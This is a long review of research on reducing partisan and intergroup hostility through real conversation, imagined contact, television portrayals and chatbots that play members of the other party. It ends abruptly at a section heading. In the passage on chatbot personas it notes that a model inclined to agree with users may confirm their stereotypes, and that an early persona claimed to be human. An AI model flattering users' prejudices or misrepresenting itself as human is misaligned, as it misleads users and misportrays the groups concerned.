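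These findings offer the best argument for replacing the human partner with a chatbot, but they also raise a serious difficulty. People who stay away because they fear a hostile confrontation might accept a partner that cannot be offended, and researchers have since directly compared people's aversion to human and AI partners. But in Brazil the benefit seems to have come from people finding that their fear was mistaken. A woman who dreads talking to a right-wing voter learns something about such voters when she has a civil hour with one, but she would learn little about how they would treat her from an hour with a chatbot.

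A short video is also a cheaper alternative to the chatbot. Blattner and Rasocha showed some participants a video in which people who had completed a conversation described it, along with facts about how much the two sides have in common. Hostility fell by 0.25 immediately afterwards. The effect was smaller but still significant among the people who had refused the 104 reais.

### A quiz with a teammate from the other party

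Another way to address avoidance is to make the meeting fun. Woodley, DeFilippis and colleagues (2025), in *Defusing political animosity in the United States*, built Tango, an online quiz game in which a Democrat and a Republican play as a team. The anonymous partners get to know each other by text chat, then agree on answers to three rounds of questions. Harvard Gazette's *Social media fueled divisions. Teaming up may help heal* (2025) gives examples of the questions. Democrats are more likely to know the main characters of the TV series *Stranger Things*, and Republicans the family from *Duck Dynasty*, so each player needs the other's knowledge. Some questions have answers awkward for one side, such as the low crime rate among immigrants or the small share of gun deaths that involve assault-style weapons.

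The game gives players a common goal, cooperation and roughly equal status, three of Allport's four conditions. Across five experiments with 4,493 people, playing for an hour with a supporter of the other party reduced negative feelings towards that party, and some of the effects lasted up to four months. Players also divided money more equally between the parties. In one experiment with 626 people, feelings towards the other party warmed by 9 degrees on the feeling thermometer, the same as after Santoro and Broockman's perfect-day call (Greene, 2024, *Building a Bigger Us*). Attitudes related to democracy also improved, but the researchers could track that improvement for only one week.

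Tango (2024) provides some evidence on behaviour from a field test with new students at Cornell University. After twenty minutes of anonymous play, 73 per cent of students in mixed liberal and conservative pairs chose to share their name and email address with their partner, compared with 60 per cent in like-minded pairs. With fewer than 200 students, the difference could be due to chance, but students in mixed pairs were clearly not avoiding each other. Students also became slightly more interested in getting to know people with opposing views, whether or not their own partner had such views, so the game itself may have caused the change.

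Tango makes contact much less demanding while still involving a real person, and people can enjoy it without wanting to reconcile with anyone. It requires two people to be online at the same time, but a chatbot would make an odd teammate. A language model can identify the characters in both television series, so it would have to hide this for its human partner to feel needed.

### The standard for an AI partner

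An AI partner has to compete with results like these, all from a single session with a real person:

| Experiment | What the pair did | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santoro and Broockman, first study | Ten-minute video call about a perfect day | 9 degrees warmer | None after three months |
| Rossiter and Carlson | Eight-minute text chat about an election | 6.2 degrees warmer | 4.5 degrees after three days |
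| Blattner and Rasocha | Video call of at least 30 minutes about policy | Gap in feelings down by 0.4 standard deviations | Smaller, but present after three months |
| Woodley and colleagues | One-hour quiz with text chat | Warmer feelings and more equal division of money | Some effects up to four months |

Rossiter and Carlson's experiment is the closest match for a typical chatbot study because its conversations were short, political and conducted in text. A chatbot that raises warmth by about 6 degrees compared with a solitary task has matched the effect of a human stranger on the day of the conversation. The longer sessions had more durable effects, but they also differed from the short ones in topic, country and format, so it is unclear whether length was the reason.

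The choice of control matters as much as the size of the effect. Chatbot studies can reproduce Santoro and Broockman's hidden-party condition by using the same chatbot, with the same manners, but never having it mention a party. Disguised follow-up surveys, like those of Combs and colleagues and of Braghieri and colleagues, are also worth copying.

Real conversations have not consistently strengthened support for democracy, so it would be unfair to expect a chatbot to do so. In the Brazilian experiment, conversations reduced support for anti-democratic practices but not for political violence. Support for democracy also rose for a week after the quiz game, but it did not rise in the two American conversation experiments in the table.

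Blattner and Rasocha's price may be the most useful measure for a chatbot meant as a step towards real contact. Researchers could ask people, before and after they talk to the chatbot, how much they would have to be paid to spend half an hour with a real supporter of the other party. If the price stays the same, the chatbot has not made them more willing to meet the other party's supporters, even if it has made them like that party more.

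## Imagining a conversation with an outgroup member

The simplest way to simulate contact is to imagine it, without a human or artificial partner. In 2009 the psychologists Richard Crisp and Rhiannon Turner proposed that imagined contact could bring some of the benefits of a real meeting. It costs almost nothing, a teacher can run it with a whole class at once, and it spares people the hostile confrontation that most of Blattner and Rasocha's participants expected. Its history is useful for judging AI personas because in both cases researchers initially found a large effect from an inexpensive substitute for contact, and other teams have since had time to check the result for imagined contact.

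### The instruction and the theory behind it

The standard instruction is to imagine meeting a stranger from the outgroup for the first time, and to picture the meeting as positive, relaxed and comfortable. This takes participants about a minute. They then write down what they imagined, which reinforces the exercise. In the usual control condition, participants imagine an outdoor scene with nobody from the outgroup in it.

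Crisp and Turner thought participants had to imagine an interaction, because just thinking about an outgroup member may only bring a stereotype to mind. They also thought the interaction had to be positive in tone, because people might otherwise picture the awkward meeting they fear.

The proposal drew on research into mental simulation, which had found that people who imagine doing something become more inclined to do it. *Can you imagine this?*, a review of imagined contact by Shamoa-Nir and Razpurker-Apfeld (2023), notes that imagining giving blood can strengthen people's intention to donate. *From imagery to intention*, by Crisp, Husnu and colleagues, describes an affective route and a cognitive route by which the exercise could work. On the affective route, picturing a relaxed conversation makes a real one seem less frightening, and the drop in anxiety improves attitudes. In an early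 experiment by Turner and colleagues, heterosexual men who imagined meeting a gay man became less anxious about such meetings and, as a result, less prejudiced. On the cognitive route, the exercise gives people a script for a real conversation, which should affect what they intend to do more than how they feel.

### One experiment and its 36 repetitions

In *Elaboration enhances the imagined contact effect*, Husnu and Crisp (2010) asked some non-Muslim participants in Britain to spend a minute imagining a conversation with a British Muslim stranger, and others to imagine walking outdoors. Participants then spent a minute describing the scene and answered four questions about how interested and willing they were to interact with British Muslims. Those who imagined the conversation scored 0.86 standard deviations higher, twice the highest estimate for real contact (0.43). In a further experiment,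 Husnu and Crisp asked people to decide when and where the conversation would take place, such as next Thursday at a bus stop. This detail, which psychologists call elaboration, made people's intentions to interact even stronger.

The first experiment's 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.14 to 1.57, which implies only about thirty participants. Publication bias is strongest in small studies, so the true effect was likely smaller than the one reported.

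*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reported a much larger test. In this "Many Labs" project, research teams repeated 13 psychological findings using the same computer-based materials. The project included 6,344 participants in 36 samples, 25 from the United States and 11 from other countries. When repeating Husnu and Crisp's first experiment, the teams left out the added time and place and removed the word "British" from the description of the stranger. In Turkey, where most participants were Muslim, the imagined stranger was a Christian.

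The pooled effect was 0.13, with a 99 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.19. All 36 samples produced a smaller effect than the original. Four showed a significant effect in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. A real but small effect would produce roughly this pattern, since an effect of 0.13 would be significant in a sample of 100 people only about one time in ten. Klein and colleagues concluded that the effect was probably slightly above zero and that the original study had overestimated it.

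Poor testing conditions are unlikely to explain the drop. Participants completed the studies one after another, but a study's position in the sequence made no difference to its effect, as it might have if they had grown tired or bored. Ten of the other findings replicated in the same sessions, some more strongly than in the original studies. The imagined contact effect was also about the same in the United States as elsewhere, and any difference between laboratory and online samples was tiny.

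An effect of 0.13 means that about 55 per cent of the people who imagined the conversation would score above the control group's average. The effect is larger than Lowe's 0.08 for real contact. This doesn't show that imagining a stranger works better than meeting one, because Klein and colleagues asked about intentions moments after the exercise and compared it with an imagined walk, while most of Lowe's experiments measured outcomes later and used stricter controls.

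### The average of more than seventy studies

*A meta-analytic test of the imagined contact hypothesis* (Miles and Crisp, 2014) pooled more than 70 studies and found an average effect of 0.35. The effect was significant for all four outcomes (attitudes, emotions, intentions and behaviour) and in both published and unpublished studies. It was stronger for intentions than for attitudes, and stronger for children than for adults. The more the instructions encouraged participants to elaborate on the setting, the larger the effect.

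Some other results fit the theory less well. Miles and Crisp found that the effect did not differ significantly with how positive the imagined interaction was, although Crisp and Turner had considered a positive tone essential. The time people spent imagining made no significant difference either. If the exercise works as a rehearsal, more practice should help, unless a minute is already enough to form a script.

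The Many Labs estimate is probably closer to the truth for the basic exercise. Its researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance and reported every sample, whereas selective reporting in small studies would also bias an average of them. Including unpublished work reduces this problem, but reviewers can include only the studies that other researchers are willing to share. Many Labs also measured intentions, on which Miles and Crisp found stronger effects than on attitudes, and still found little more than a third of their overall average effect. However, it used the plainest version of the exercise, so it does not rule out a larger effect from a more detailed scene.

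Defenders of imagined contact replied that the Many Labs effect was statistically significant and similar to the average that earlier studies had found for the same outgroup. This is a fair argument that the effect exists, but it also implies that the estimate of 0.86 was several times too high.

Crisp and Birtel (2014), in *Reducing Prejudice Through Mental Imagery*, answered a critical replication of a different experiment. They objected that it drew conclusions from one finding about a field of more than 70 studies with many versions of the task. The original study had compared versions of the task and was not designed to test whether imagined contact works at all. They preferred to treat the replication as evidence about the conditions under which imagined contact works. One failed replication cannot settle the matter, but if each failure only adds another condition, no result could ever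 count against the hypothesis. Pettigrew made the same complaint about the growing list of conditions for real contact.

A later Italian experiment used a stricter control than an imagined walk. Visintin, Rullo and Lo Destro (2024), in *Imagine Being Humble*, asked 464 university students to imagine a half-hour conversation on a train or bus with a woman they did not know. Some imagined talking to Mouna, an immigrant from Morocco, and others to Roberta, who had a typical Italian name. The standard conditions therefore differed only in whether the woman was an immigrant. Santoro and Broockman applied the same logic in their calls with a partner whose party was not disclosed.

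Imagining Mouna had no detectable effect on anxiety about meeting immigrants, on prejudice or on intentions to have contact. Intentions averaged 5.67 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.55 in the control condition. The difference, about 0.1 standard deviations, is close to the Many Labs figure but too small for an experiment of this size to distinguish from zero.

A third group received extra instructions to be curious about Mouna's culture and to reflect on privilege and inequality. They reported less anxiety (2.52 on a seven-point scale, against 2.78 for the standard exercise), but no less prejudice and no stronger intentions. Visintin and colleagues suggest that students may already have been too tolerant for the exercise to help. The students rated immigrants at about 82 out of 100 on average, and other research has found that imagined contact does more for prejudiced people. Distractions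 at home may also have weakened the online exercise.

### Practice for a real meeting

Soon after Crisp and Turner published their proposal, the psychologists Rebecca Bigler and Julie Hughes questioned whether a few minutes of imagining in a laboratory could have much effect on prejudice outside it, where people hear hostile messages about other groups for years. Defenders answered that they had never meant imagined contact to replace real contact. They saw it as preparation, useful where groups live apart or are too anxious to meet, because it could make people more willing to try real contact.

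The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. There is little evidence that imagined contact works as a treatment for prejudice on its own. Most studies measure its effects straight after the exercise, usually with questionnaires, so participants may be giving the answers they think the researchers want. Research on other ways of reducing prejudice has a similar weakness. Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2021), in *Prejudice Reduction*, reviewed 418 experiments and found that 76 per cent tested brief, "light touch" interventions whose long-term effects are uncertain.

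It is more plausible that imagined contact prepares people for real contact, since the effect is at least on the right outcome. But few experiments have followed people into a real meeting. *Reducing Prejudice with (Elaborated) Imagined and Physical Intergroup Contact Interventions* describes a test with 42 British adults who attended two sessions at least a week apart. Those who did an elaborated imagined contact exercise in the first session and met an outgroup member in the second thought better of the group afterward. Those who had real contact in both sessions did not change. This fits the idea that imagining contact prepares people for it. But each condition had only about twenty people, so chance could easily produce the same pattern, and an improvement in only one condition does not show that the two conditions differ.

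Imagined contact may be better used in longer school programmes. Visintin and colleagues describe a three-session programme in Italian primary schools that reduced children's implicit prejudice against immigrants, meaning prejudice measured indirectly instead of by asking. It also strengthened their intentions to behave well towards immigrants. A more elaborate programme increased children's intentions to act against the bullying and exclusion of children with disabilities. These programmes involved far more than one minute of imagining, and the children went to school with many members of the groups they imagined meeting.

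Jarrett (2016), in *The "imagined contact" intervention for reducing prejudice can backfire*, describes research in which imagining a conversation increased anxiety about the other group for some people in some circumstances. A person who finds it hard to picture a relaxed conversation may rehearse a tense one instead. This matters for any programme that sends participants straight from the exercise to a real meeting.

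The evidence therefore supports a more modest claim than the first results or the case for preparation suggested. Imagining a pleasant conversation with an outgroup member makes people say, right afterward, that they are slightly more willing to have a real one. Testing whether it also makes them more likely to show up, or makes the conversation go better, would require randomly assigning several thousand people to imagine a conversation or do something else, then inviting them all to a real meeting and recording who came and how it went.

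The same sequence could occur with chatbots. An early study may find a large effect on willingness to meet the other side, measured right after the chat, and a replication with thousands of people may find only a fraction of it. The chatbot experiments by Lira Luttges and colleagues reduce that risk by including, among other features, a control group that had an equally polite AI conversation about an apolitical topic and a follow-up one week later. The remaining safeguard is replication by other teams, which did the most to change conclusions about imagined contact.

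### Where the imagined person comes from

In the Italian experiment, the instruction specified a name, a sex, a country and a bus or train, and the students had to invent Mouna's clothes, opinions, accent and sense of humour. A student with Moroccan friends could draw on them, but a student without any had to rely on films, news reports and hearsay. An instruction to keep the conversation pleasant does not correct this, because a student can imagine a pleasant conversation with a stereotype.

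Researchers have tried to control the imagined person by adding details, with mixed results. Visintin and colleagues cite experiments in which imagined contact, like real contact, worked better when the group memberships were prominent and the stranger seemed typical. They also cite evidence that a stranger who contradicts the stereotype can strengthen the effect. Shamoa-Nir and Razpurker-Apfeld warn that visible signs of membership, such as religious clothing, can make people feel threatened and worsen their attitudes. They expect a casually dressed stranger to do more good. But people may like someone with no visible connection to the group without changing their view of the group.

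The benefits also tend to be smaller for minorities than for majorities. Shamoa-Nir and Razpurker-Apfeld suggest that minority members may expect discrimination, which makes a friendly encounter harder to believe in. They may also fear that friendly contact will make their lower status seem legitimate. Minority participants may have to ignore past experience to imagine being welcomed.

A designer of an AI persona must also choose between a typical outgroup member and a surprising one, but has much closer control over what the persona is like. Lira Luttges and colleagues mention a proposal by Hermann and colleagues to build AI agents that deliberately contradict the negative stereotype of their group. Someone with no Moroccan acquaintances could hear a persona express opinions they would never have thought to give Mouna, but they usually couldn't tell whether a Moroccan immigrant would recognise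 those opinions.

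## Watching outgroup members on screen

A television series supplies the details that the Italian students had to invent for Mouna, and viewers can follow the same person for years. They may get to know an outgroup member through the screen (parasocial contact) or watch someone from their own group get along with one (vicarious contact). Research on television therefore gives some idea of what an outgroup member can achieve without being able to hear or respond to the viewer.

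### Why a character might work like an acquaintance

In 1956 Horton and Wohl argued that radio, television and films give audiences the illusion of knowing a performer face to face. Schiappa, Gregg and Hewes built on this idea in *The Parasocial Contact Hypothesis* (2005), proposing that watching outgroup members on television could reduce prejudice in much the same way as meeting them.

There is evidence that people judge on-screen characters as they judge acquaintances, by how likeable, predictable and similar to themselves they seem. Viewers know that a character is fictional but seldom keep it in mind. They describe television personalities, neighbours and friends in similar terms, and respond to losing a favourite personality somewhat as they would to a break-up.

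Liking a character can then improve a viewer's attitude toward the character's group. A viewer who likes a gay character but dislikes gay men has two conflicting attitudes, and can relieve the discomfort by thinking better of gay men. But the viewer can also decide that the character is an exception, so it helps if the character seems typical of the group.

Equal status and common goals hardly apply to someone watching television. Schiappa and colleagues therefore proposed instead that viewers should see a lot of several different, likeable characters who clearly belong to the group. They also expected television to reduce prejudice most among people who know few members of the group. In their earlier survey about the comedy *Will & Grace*, students who felt more involved with the characters were less prejudiced against gay men. This association was strongest among students with few or no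 gay acquaintances, and was not significant among those with three or more gay friends.

### Three programmes and their student audiences

Schiappa and colleagues tested the idea on students at a university in the American Midwest. The effects in the table are approximate differences in average scores, measured in standard deviations.

| Programme | What students watched | Students | Comparison | Improvement in attitudes |
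|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Six Feet Under*, a drama about a family funeral home | Ten episodes over five weeks | 174 | Survey answers from before the viewing | 0.4 |
| *Queer Eye for the Straight Guy*, a makeover show with five gay hosts | Three episodes in one session | 160 | Random group that answered the survey before watching television | 0.5 |
| *Dress to Kill*, a stand-up special by Eddie Izzard | The 80-minute show | 61 | Random group that heard a lecture on public speaking | 0.4 |

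*Six Feet Under* has two very different gay characters, a reserved funeral director who is slowly coming out and an assertive police officer. This study has the weakest design because the students had chosen a course about the series. There was also no control group, so anything else that happened during those five weeks could have changed their attitudes.

The *Queer Eye* experiment used random assignment. Answering questions about gay men beforehand might make people watch the show differently, so half of the students answered no questions until afterward. This made no detectable difference to their later scores.

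In both studies, students thought better of gay men in general afterwards, not only of the men on screen, but no better of lesbians. This is some evidence that they were not simply trying to look tolerant, since they could have done that on the questions about lesbians too. They may still have guessed that the researchers were mainly interested in gay men.

Schiappa and colleagues also asked students how well adjectives such as "affectionate", "assertive" and "reliable" describe gay men in general. The ratings of students who watched *Queer Eye* shifted more than three times as much as those of the control group, and students whose ratings shifted most also tended to lose the most prejudice. But the measure counts shifts in either direction, so it cannot show whether the students' view of gay men became more accurate. A show in which five gay men give advice on clothes and grooming could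 reduce hostility while reinforcing a stereotype.

Izzard performed the stand-up show in women's clothing and talked about being a transvestite, the term the researchers also used. Students who watched it became less prejudiced against male transvestites, while the control group did not change. The viewers' beliefs also changed more than the control group's, but some questions covered points Izzard had just explained, such as that most transvestites are heterosexual, so part of this change may only be students remembering the show. Students who liked Izzard more had better attitudes afterwards, but their attitudes had not improved more, so they may have been more tolerant from the start.

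There is only weak evidence that television helps most where real contact is scarce. Students without close gay friends or colleagues changed more after watching *Queer Eye*, but the difference barely reached significance, and the *Six Feet Under* study showed no such pattern. Schiappa and colleagues did not test whether any of the changes lasted.

### Good and bad portrayals

*Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice* (Banas, Bessarabova and Massey, 2020) later pooled many such tests, covering 79 cases and 21,857 people. Positive portrayals were associated with less prejudice (a correlation of −0.23) and negative portrayals with more (0.31). The two correlations did not differ significantly in strength, so a hostile portrayal can probably do at least as much harm as a friendly one does good. The correlation for positive portrayals is close to the −0.21 that Pettigrew and Tropp found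 for real contact. Anxiety and empathy helped to explain both links, as they do for real contact. Parasocial and vicarious contact had similar effects, and longer exposure did not have a larger effect.

Experiments produced larger effects than surveys. This is somewhat reassuring, because tolerant people probably choose programmes with outgroup characters, which would inflate only the survey effects. But experiments on intergroup contact also showed large effects until researchers looked only at preregistered studies.

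*Media influences on ethnic majority attitudes toward ethnic minorities* (2026), a newer and broader review, is less encouraging. It combines 1,587 estimates from 155 articles, with about 350,000 respondents. Favourable and unfavourable portrayals were only weakly related to majority members' attitudes toward minorities, and the link was stronger for unfavourable ones. The total amount of media people consumed made no significant difference.

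Majority attitudes were related to evaluations from the ethnic outgroup, but not to evaluations from the majority itself. A chatbot that plays a member of a minority doesn't fit clearly into either category, because it speaks in the first person as a member of the group but isn't one. Users who know this may give its words less weight.

### A film about a workshop

One careful test of vicarious contact in American politics used a 50-minute documentary about a workshop run by Braver Angels, a nonprofit that brings Democrats and Republicans together. The workshop was filmed shortly after the 2016 presidential election. The documentary shows ordinary voters with fairly typical views for their parties, and two of the participants become friends.

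Ankori-Karlinsky, Blair and colleagues (2025), in *Content that's as good as contact?*, randomly assigned 2,573 Americans to watch this film, one of two five-minute versions of it, a 50-minute film about migrating wildebeest, or nothing. The wildebeest film served as a placebo. Some people drop out when assigned a long film, and if they are also the most hostile or impatient, the remaining viewers will look friendlier than a group that watched nothing. The two long films took the same time and viewers of each were paid the same extra $20, so similar people should have dropped out of both groups.

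Five days later, on average, viewers of the documentary were 0.14 standard deviations less polarized than viewers of the wildebeest film, in a sample of 584 matched to the national population. The polarization index combined warmth, trust, comfort with friends and neighbours from the other party, and two questions about threat and opposition. Viewers also held weaker negative stereotypes. They did not come to believe that the parties agreed more on abortion, family leave or same-sex marriage, so the film seems to have improved their opinion of people in the other party without hiding the disagreements.

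The film raised the share of people who followed a link to the Braver Angels newsletter by 7.7 percentage points, but it did not make people more likely to donate part of their payment to organisations that work against polarization. Clicking a link takes little effort, so this is modest evidence that the film made people want more contact.

After about 50 days the effect was no longer statistically significant, which Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues interpret as decay. But the estimate was 0.115, or 82 per cent of the original, and fewer people answered the later survey, so the data are about as consistent with an effect that lasted as with one that faded. By then, more people had also dropped out of one film group than the other, which makes the later result less reliable.

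The same kind of workshop had earlier reduced polarization among college students by 0.184, measured two weeks later. The film's effect was therefore about three quarters as large, although the samples, comparison groups and timing differed. A workshop costs about $1,130 for at most 32 people, or roughly $35 each. Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues point out that the film would reach more than three times as many people for the same money, even if each viewer were paid $10.

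This calculation assumes that people will watch. Participants in the trial had agreed twice to watch a long film for extra pay. At home, those who most dislike the other party can choose something else, so they may avoid these films as they avoid real contact, though probably less. A shorter film might help. The researchers found no evidence that the five-minute versions reduced polarization less than the long one, but uneven dropout makes that comparison unreliable.

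### Four minutes of strangers getting along

A much shorter video produced a larger immediate effect. In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) chose 25 of 252 ideas submitted by academics and practitioners and tested them together on 32,059 American partisans. They used the same measures and control group for every treatment, so the treatments can be compared directly.

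The treatment that most reduced partisan animosity was a video, about four minutes long, in which pairs of British people with opposing politics get to know each other and get on well. It reduced animosity by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, about half a standard deviation, compared with 5.0 points for the average treatment. The scale combined a feeling thermometer with a decision about how to divide 50 cents of real money with a stranger from the other party.

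The people in the video were not American Democrats or Republicans, so viewers learned nothing directly about the group they then rated. The video may have shown them that people can disagree and still like each other, or it may have put them in a better mood. Other treatments that worked well included short videos in which Americans from different backgrounds talked about themselves (9.0 points) and texts stressing what both parties share.

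The gap between 0.5 for this video and 0.14 for the documentary is weak evidence that the video works better. Voelkel and colleagues measured animosity straight after the video and compared its viewers with people who had received no treatment, while the documentary was compared with another film five days later. When they surveyed some participants again after about two weeks, effects on animosity had shrunk to 32 per cent of their original size on average. If the video's effect shrank at the same rate, about 3.4 points would remain.

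Treatments that reduced animosity did not reliably reduce support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election. Across the 25 treatments, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.25.

One of the 25 treatments was a chatbot that asked participants to guess where Democrats and Republicans stood on various issues, then told them how far apart the parties really were. It reduced animosity by 3.3 points, less than a third of the video's effect. A treatment that conveyed similar facts without a chatbot reduced animosity by 3.4 points, so the small effect was probably due to the facts rather than the chatbot. The chatbot did not play a member of the other party, so we can infer little from this result about one that does.

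Partisan news is a less carefully chosen form of screen contact. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers identify a simple way to soften deep political divides*, describes surveys by Muhammad Ehab Rasul, Samantha Moore-Berg and colleagues. In a survey of 761 Americans, people who followed more news from the other party's side felt more connected to the party members they saw there, a bond the researchers call a political parasocial relationship. Those who felt more connected also thought the other party disliked them less. But people who already expect goodwill may be more willing to watch the other side's news. Dolan also mentions a 2018 field experiment in which paying people to follow opposing political views on social media made them more polarized.

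### A character and a chatbot

The clearest advantage of a chatbot over an on-screen character is that it replies. A series covers only the questions its writers thought of, while someone talking to a persona can ask about whatever puts them off the group. *Parasocial relationships on YouTube reduce prejudice towards mental health issues* points out that viewers learn about people on screen but have no meaningful way to tell them anything in return. A chatbot responds to what users say about themselves, which could make it feel more like an acquaintance. Pereira da Costa and colleagues found larger effects for direct digital contact than for indirect forms, which also suggests that taking part helps, although the direct contact in their review was mostly with real people.

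The same flexibility could weaken the effect. Viewers cannot change how a police officer in a drama behaves, but chatbot users can steer the persona with their questions, and a model that tends to agree with them may confirm what they already believed. A hostile user could then receive the kind of negative portrayal that Banas and colleagues link to greater prejudice. A conversation can also turn into an argument. Film viewers do not have to defend their views, whereas people in Santoro and Broockman's study who explained their party's merits to other callers came away feeling unheard.

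A television series has named writers and producers, and members of the group it portrays can watch the same episodes as everyone else and complain about them. Nobody writes or approves a chatbot's individual replies, and each user sees a different conversation in private. If the model portrays the group inaccurately, members of the group may never find out, which could be unfair to them. A chatbot could also have less effect on users' attitudes. The hosts of *Queer Eye* and the voters in the documentary are real people who chose to appear, so viewers had some reason to draw conclusions from them about others like them.

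Researchers could measure how much taking part in the conversation adds by having some people talk to a simulated outgroup member and others read a transcript of someone else's conversation with it. If reading worked as well as talking, designers could use a fixed transcript, which members of the group could check and correct before anyone else saw it.

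## Partisans talking to a chatbot that represents the other party

In July 2026, Lira Luttges and colleagues published five preregistered studies, with 3,960 American partisans in total, of conversations with a chatbot that represents the other party. They asked whether these chats could "substitute for the contact people shun". The term they use, "synthetic contact", goes back to *Reducing prejudice with counter-stereotypical AI* (Hermann, De Freitas and Puntoni, 2025), which proposed using AI products as stand-ins for outgroup members. Puntoni is an author of both papers.

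The researchers recruited participants through websites that pay people to take part in research. Warmth in the table is a rating of the other party on the feeling thermometer.

| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion | 608 from both parties | Choose between a three-minute chat and reflecting on death | AI partner or human partner | 5.06 minutes of reflection to avoid the AI, 9.65 to avoid the human |
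| Before and after | 500 from both parties | Ten-minute chat about environmental policy | Their own earlier ratings | 4.3 degrees warmer |
| Three groups | 679 Democrats | Ten-minute chat about environmental policy | Chat about pets, or an arcade game | Warmth of 29.2, against 17.0 and 17.1 |
| Costly choice | 1,069 from both parties | Five-minute chat about immigration | Chat about pets | 67 per cent chose a real cross-party talk, against 61 |
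| One week later | 1,104 Democrats | Five-minute chat about environmental policy | Chat about pets | 9.75 degrees warmer at once, 1.03 after a week |

### Avoiding a person and avoiding a chatbot

The case for simulated contact depends on people accepting it when they would refuse to talk to a real opponent. One experiment tested this by offering each participant a three-minute text chat about immigration with either an AI representing the other party or a live supporter of that party, chosen at random. Participants could avoid the chat by writing about their own death instead.

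The software first offered ten minutes of reflection as the alternative to the chat. It lengthened the reflection whenever someone chose it and shortened it whenever they chose the chat, in steps that shrank from five minutes to fifteen seconds. These adjustments approached the length at which the person found the two options equally bad. Participants then had to do whatever they had picked in the last round, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

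On average, participants were willing to reflect on death for 9.65 minutes to avoid a human opponent and 5.06 minutes to avoid an AI one. The gap appeared among both Democrats and Republicans. But the medians were 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, only 23 seconds apart, so the typical participant barely distinguished between the two. Most of the difference in the averages comes from a minority who would reflect for a long time to avoid a person.

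Both medians are also close to three minutes, the length of the chat. Someone who disliked both options equally and wanted to finish the survey would pick whichever was shorter, and so would switch at about three minutes. For many participants, the method may have measured impatience more than aversion. A participant who worked out the rule could also keep choosing the chat until the reflection had shrunk to fifteen seconds, and then choose to reflect. Blattner and Rasocha prevented this kind of strategy in Brazil by paying a sum that did not depend on the one a participant named.

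The strongly averse minority still matters because a substitute would be most useful to them. In Brazil, the most hostile partisans were the most avoidant. Lira Luttges and colleagues found no such pattern in their own preregistered test, where the advantage of the AI partner was about the same for strong and weak partisans. It is therefore unclear who the averse minority are. They may be anxious about talking to strangers of any party, in which case a chatbot would spare them a social difficulty rather than a political one. Offering a third group a chat with a stranger from their own party would have distinguished this anxiety from aversion to the other party.

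The researchers found no insults, profanity or name-calling in any of the live conversations with human opponents. In one, a Republican agreed with a Democrat that immigrating legally is harder than people think, and added that this was not a popular view among other Republicans. The Democrat felt much the same about other Democrats. Everyone in these conversations had chosen to talk, so the transcripts can't show how the people most averse to talking would have fared.

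### The instructions behind the chatbot

Lira Luttges and colleagues wrote two quite different prompts for the chatbot. They used the shorter one, which gave OpenAI's GPT-4o little more than a party label, in the before-and-after study and the three-group experiment. Even so, the replies were mild. When a Democrat described traditional values as closed-minded, the Republican chatbot answered that people interpret those values in many ways and that plenty of Republicans are looking for common ground. On the environment, it favoured clean energy without too many regulations.

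The choice study and the one-week study used a newer model, GPT-5.2-mini, with much longer instructions. Besides presenting itself as a bot and acknowledging what is reasonable on the other side, the chatbot now had to prefer stories to ideology and ask questions. It also had to joke at its own expense, bring up shared values where they fitted, and be willing to admit what its own party gets wrong.

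The researchers changed the chatbot to stop it from claiming to be human and to make it sound less like a television pundit. The paper still describes it as representing a typical member of the other party, but the revised chatbot is closer to a trained participant in a Braver Angels workshop.

The revision changed the model, the chatbot's politeness, and its disclosure that it was a bot all at once, so comparing the early studies with the later ones cannot show the effect of any single change.

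The chatbot in the control condition had the same short instructions throughout. It was told to debate whether cats or dogs are better, probe the user's arguments, look for points of disagreement and avoid politics. Lira Luttges and colleagues describe the two chatbots as following the same politeness norms, but the revised partisan chatbot was instructed to look for agreement, while the control chatbot was instructed to look for disagreement. This could have made the control chat slightly less pleasant in the two later studies, and so made the partisan chatbot look better.

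### Warmth after ten minutes

In the before-and-after study, 248 Democrats talked to a Republican chatbot and 252 Republicans talked to a Democratic one. Their task was to learn how the other party thinks about environmental policy. Average warmth towards the other party rose from 29.3 to 33.7 degrees. Warmth towards participants' own party fell by only about one degree, so the gap narrowed mostly because they felt warmer towards the other party. About half of the participants became warmer, and most of the rest did not change. Participants also came away with a more accurate idea of the other party's environmental attitudes.

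This study had no control group. Some participants may have given a higher rating the second time because they assumed the researchers wanted one.

In the three-group experiment, researchers randomly assigned Democrats to spend ten minutes with the Republican chatbot, the pet chatbot or the arcade game *Space Invaders*, and asked for a warmth rating straight afterwards. Ratings averaged 29.2 degrees after the Republican chatbot, 17.0 after the pet chatbot and 17.1 after the game. The 12-degree difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, and about twice the 6.2 degrees that Rossiter and Carlson found after eight minutes of texting between real partisans, although their participants came from both parties and their control group wrote essays.

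The pet chatbot and *Space Invaders* had practically the same result. If a lively chat with a machine were enough to make people feel kinder, the pet chatbot should have beaten the game. Whatever raised the ratings was therefore specific to the Republican conversation.

Unlike participants in the other two tasks, however, those who talked to the Republican chatbot were told to play a non-partisan policy researcher who wanted to learn how Republicans think. Adopting a neutral role and listening for ten minutes is a perspective-taking exercise, and it might raise warmth even if the answers came from a leaflet. It also gives participants a strong hint about the purpose of the study, so they can guess which way the researchers hope the thermometer will move. Participants in the alien-shooting task get no such hint.

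Uneven exclusions raise another doubt. The researchers recruited 753 Democrats and kept 679 after applying rules set in advance, such as removing anyone who switched browser tabs more than twice during the task. That left 198 people in the Republican chatbot group, 244 in the pet group and 237 in the game group. If the groups started out about equal, the rules removed roughly a fifth of the first group and only a few per cent of the others. They would have removed people who gave up on a dull political chat and looked at something else, making the chatbot group look friendlier than it really was. This could explain some of the effect, but the effect is too large for it to explain all.

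Both experiments that randomly assigned people and measured warmth included only Democrats. The only evidence that Republicans warm to Democrats after talking to a chatbot comes from the study without a control group, in which Republicans' warmth toward the other party rose by about 3.5 degrees and Democrats' by about 5.

### Choosing a real conversation

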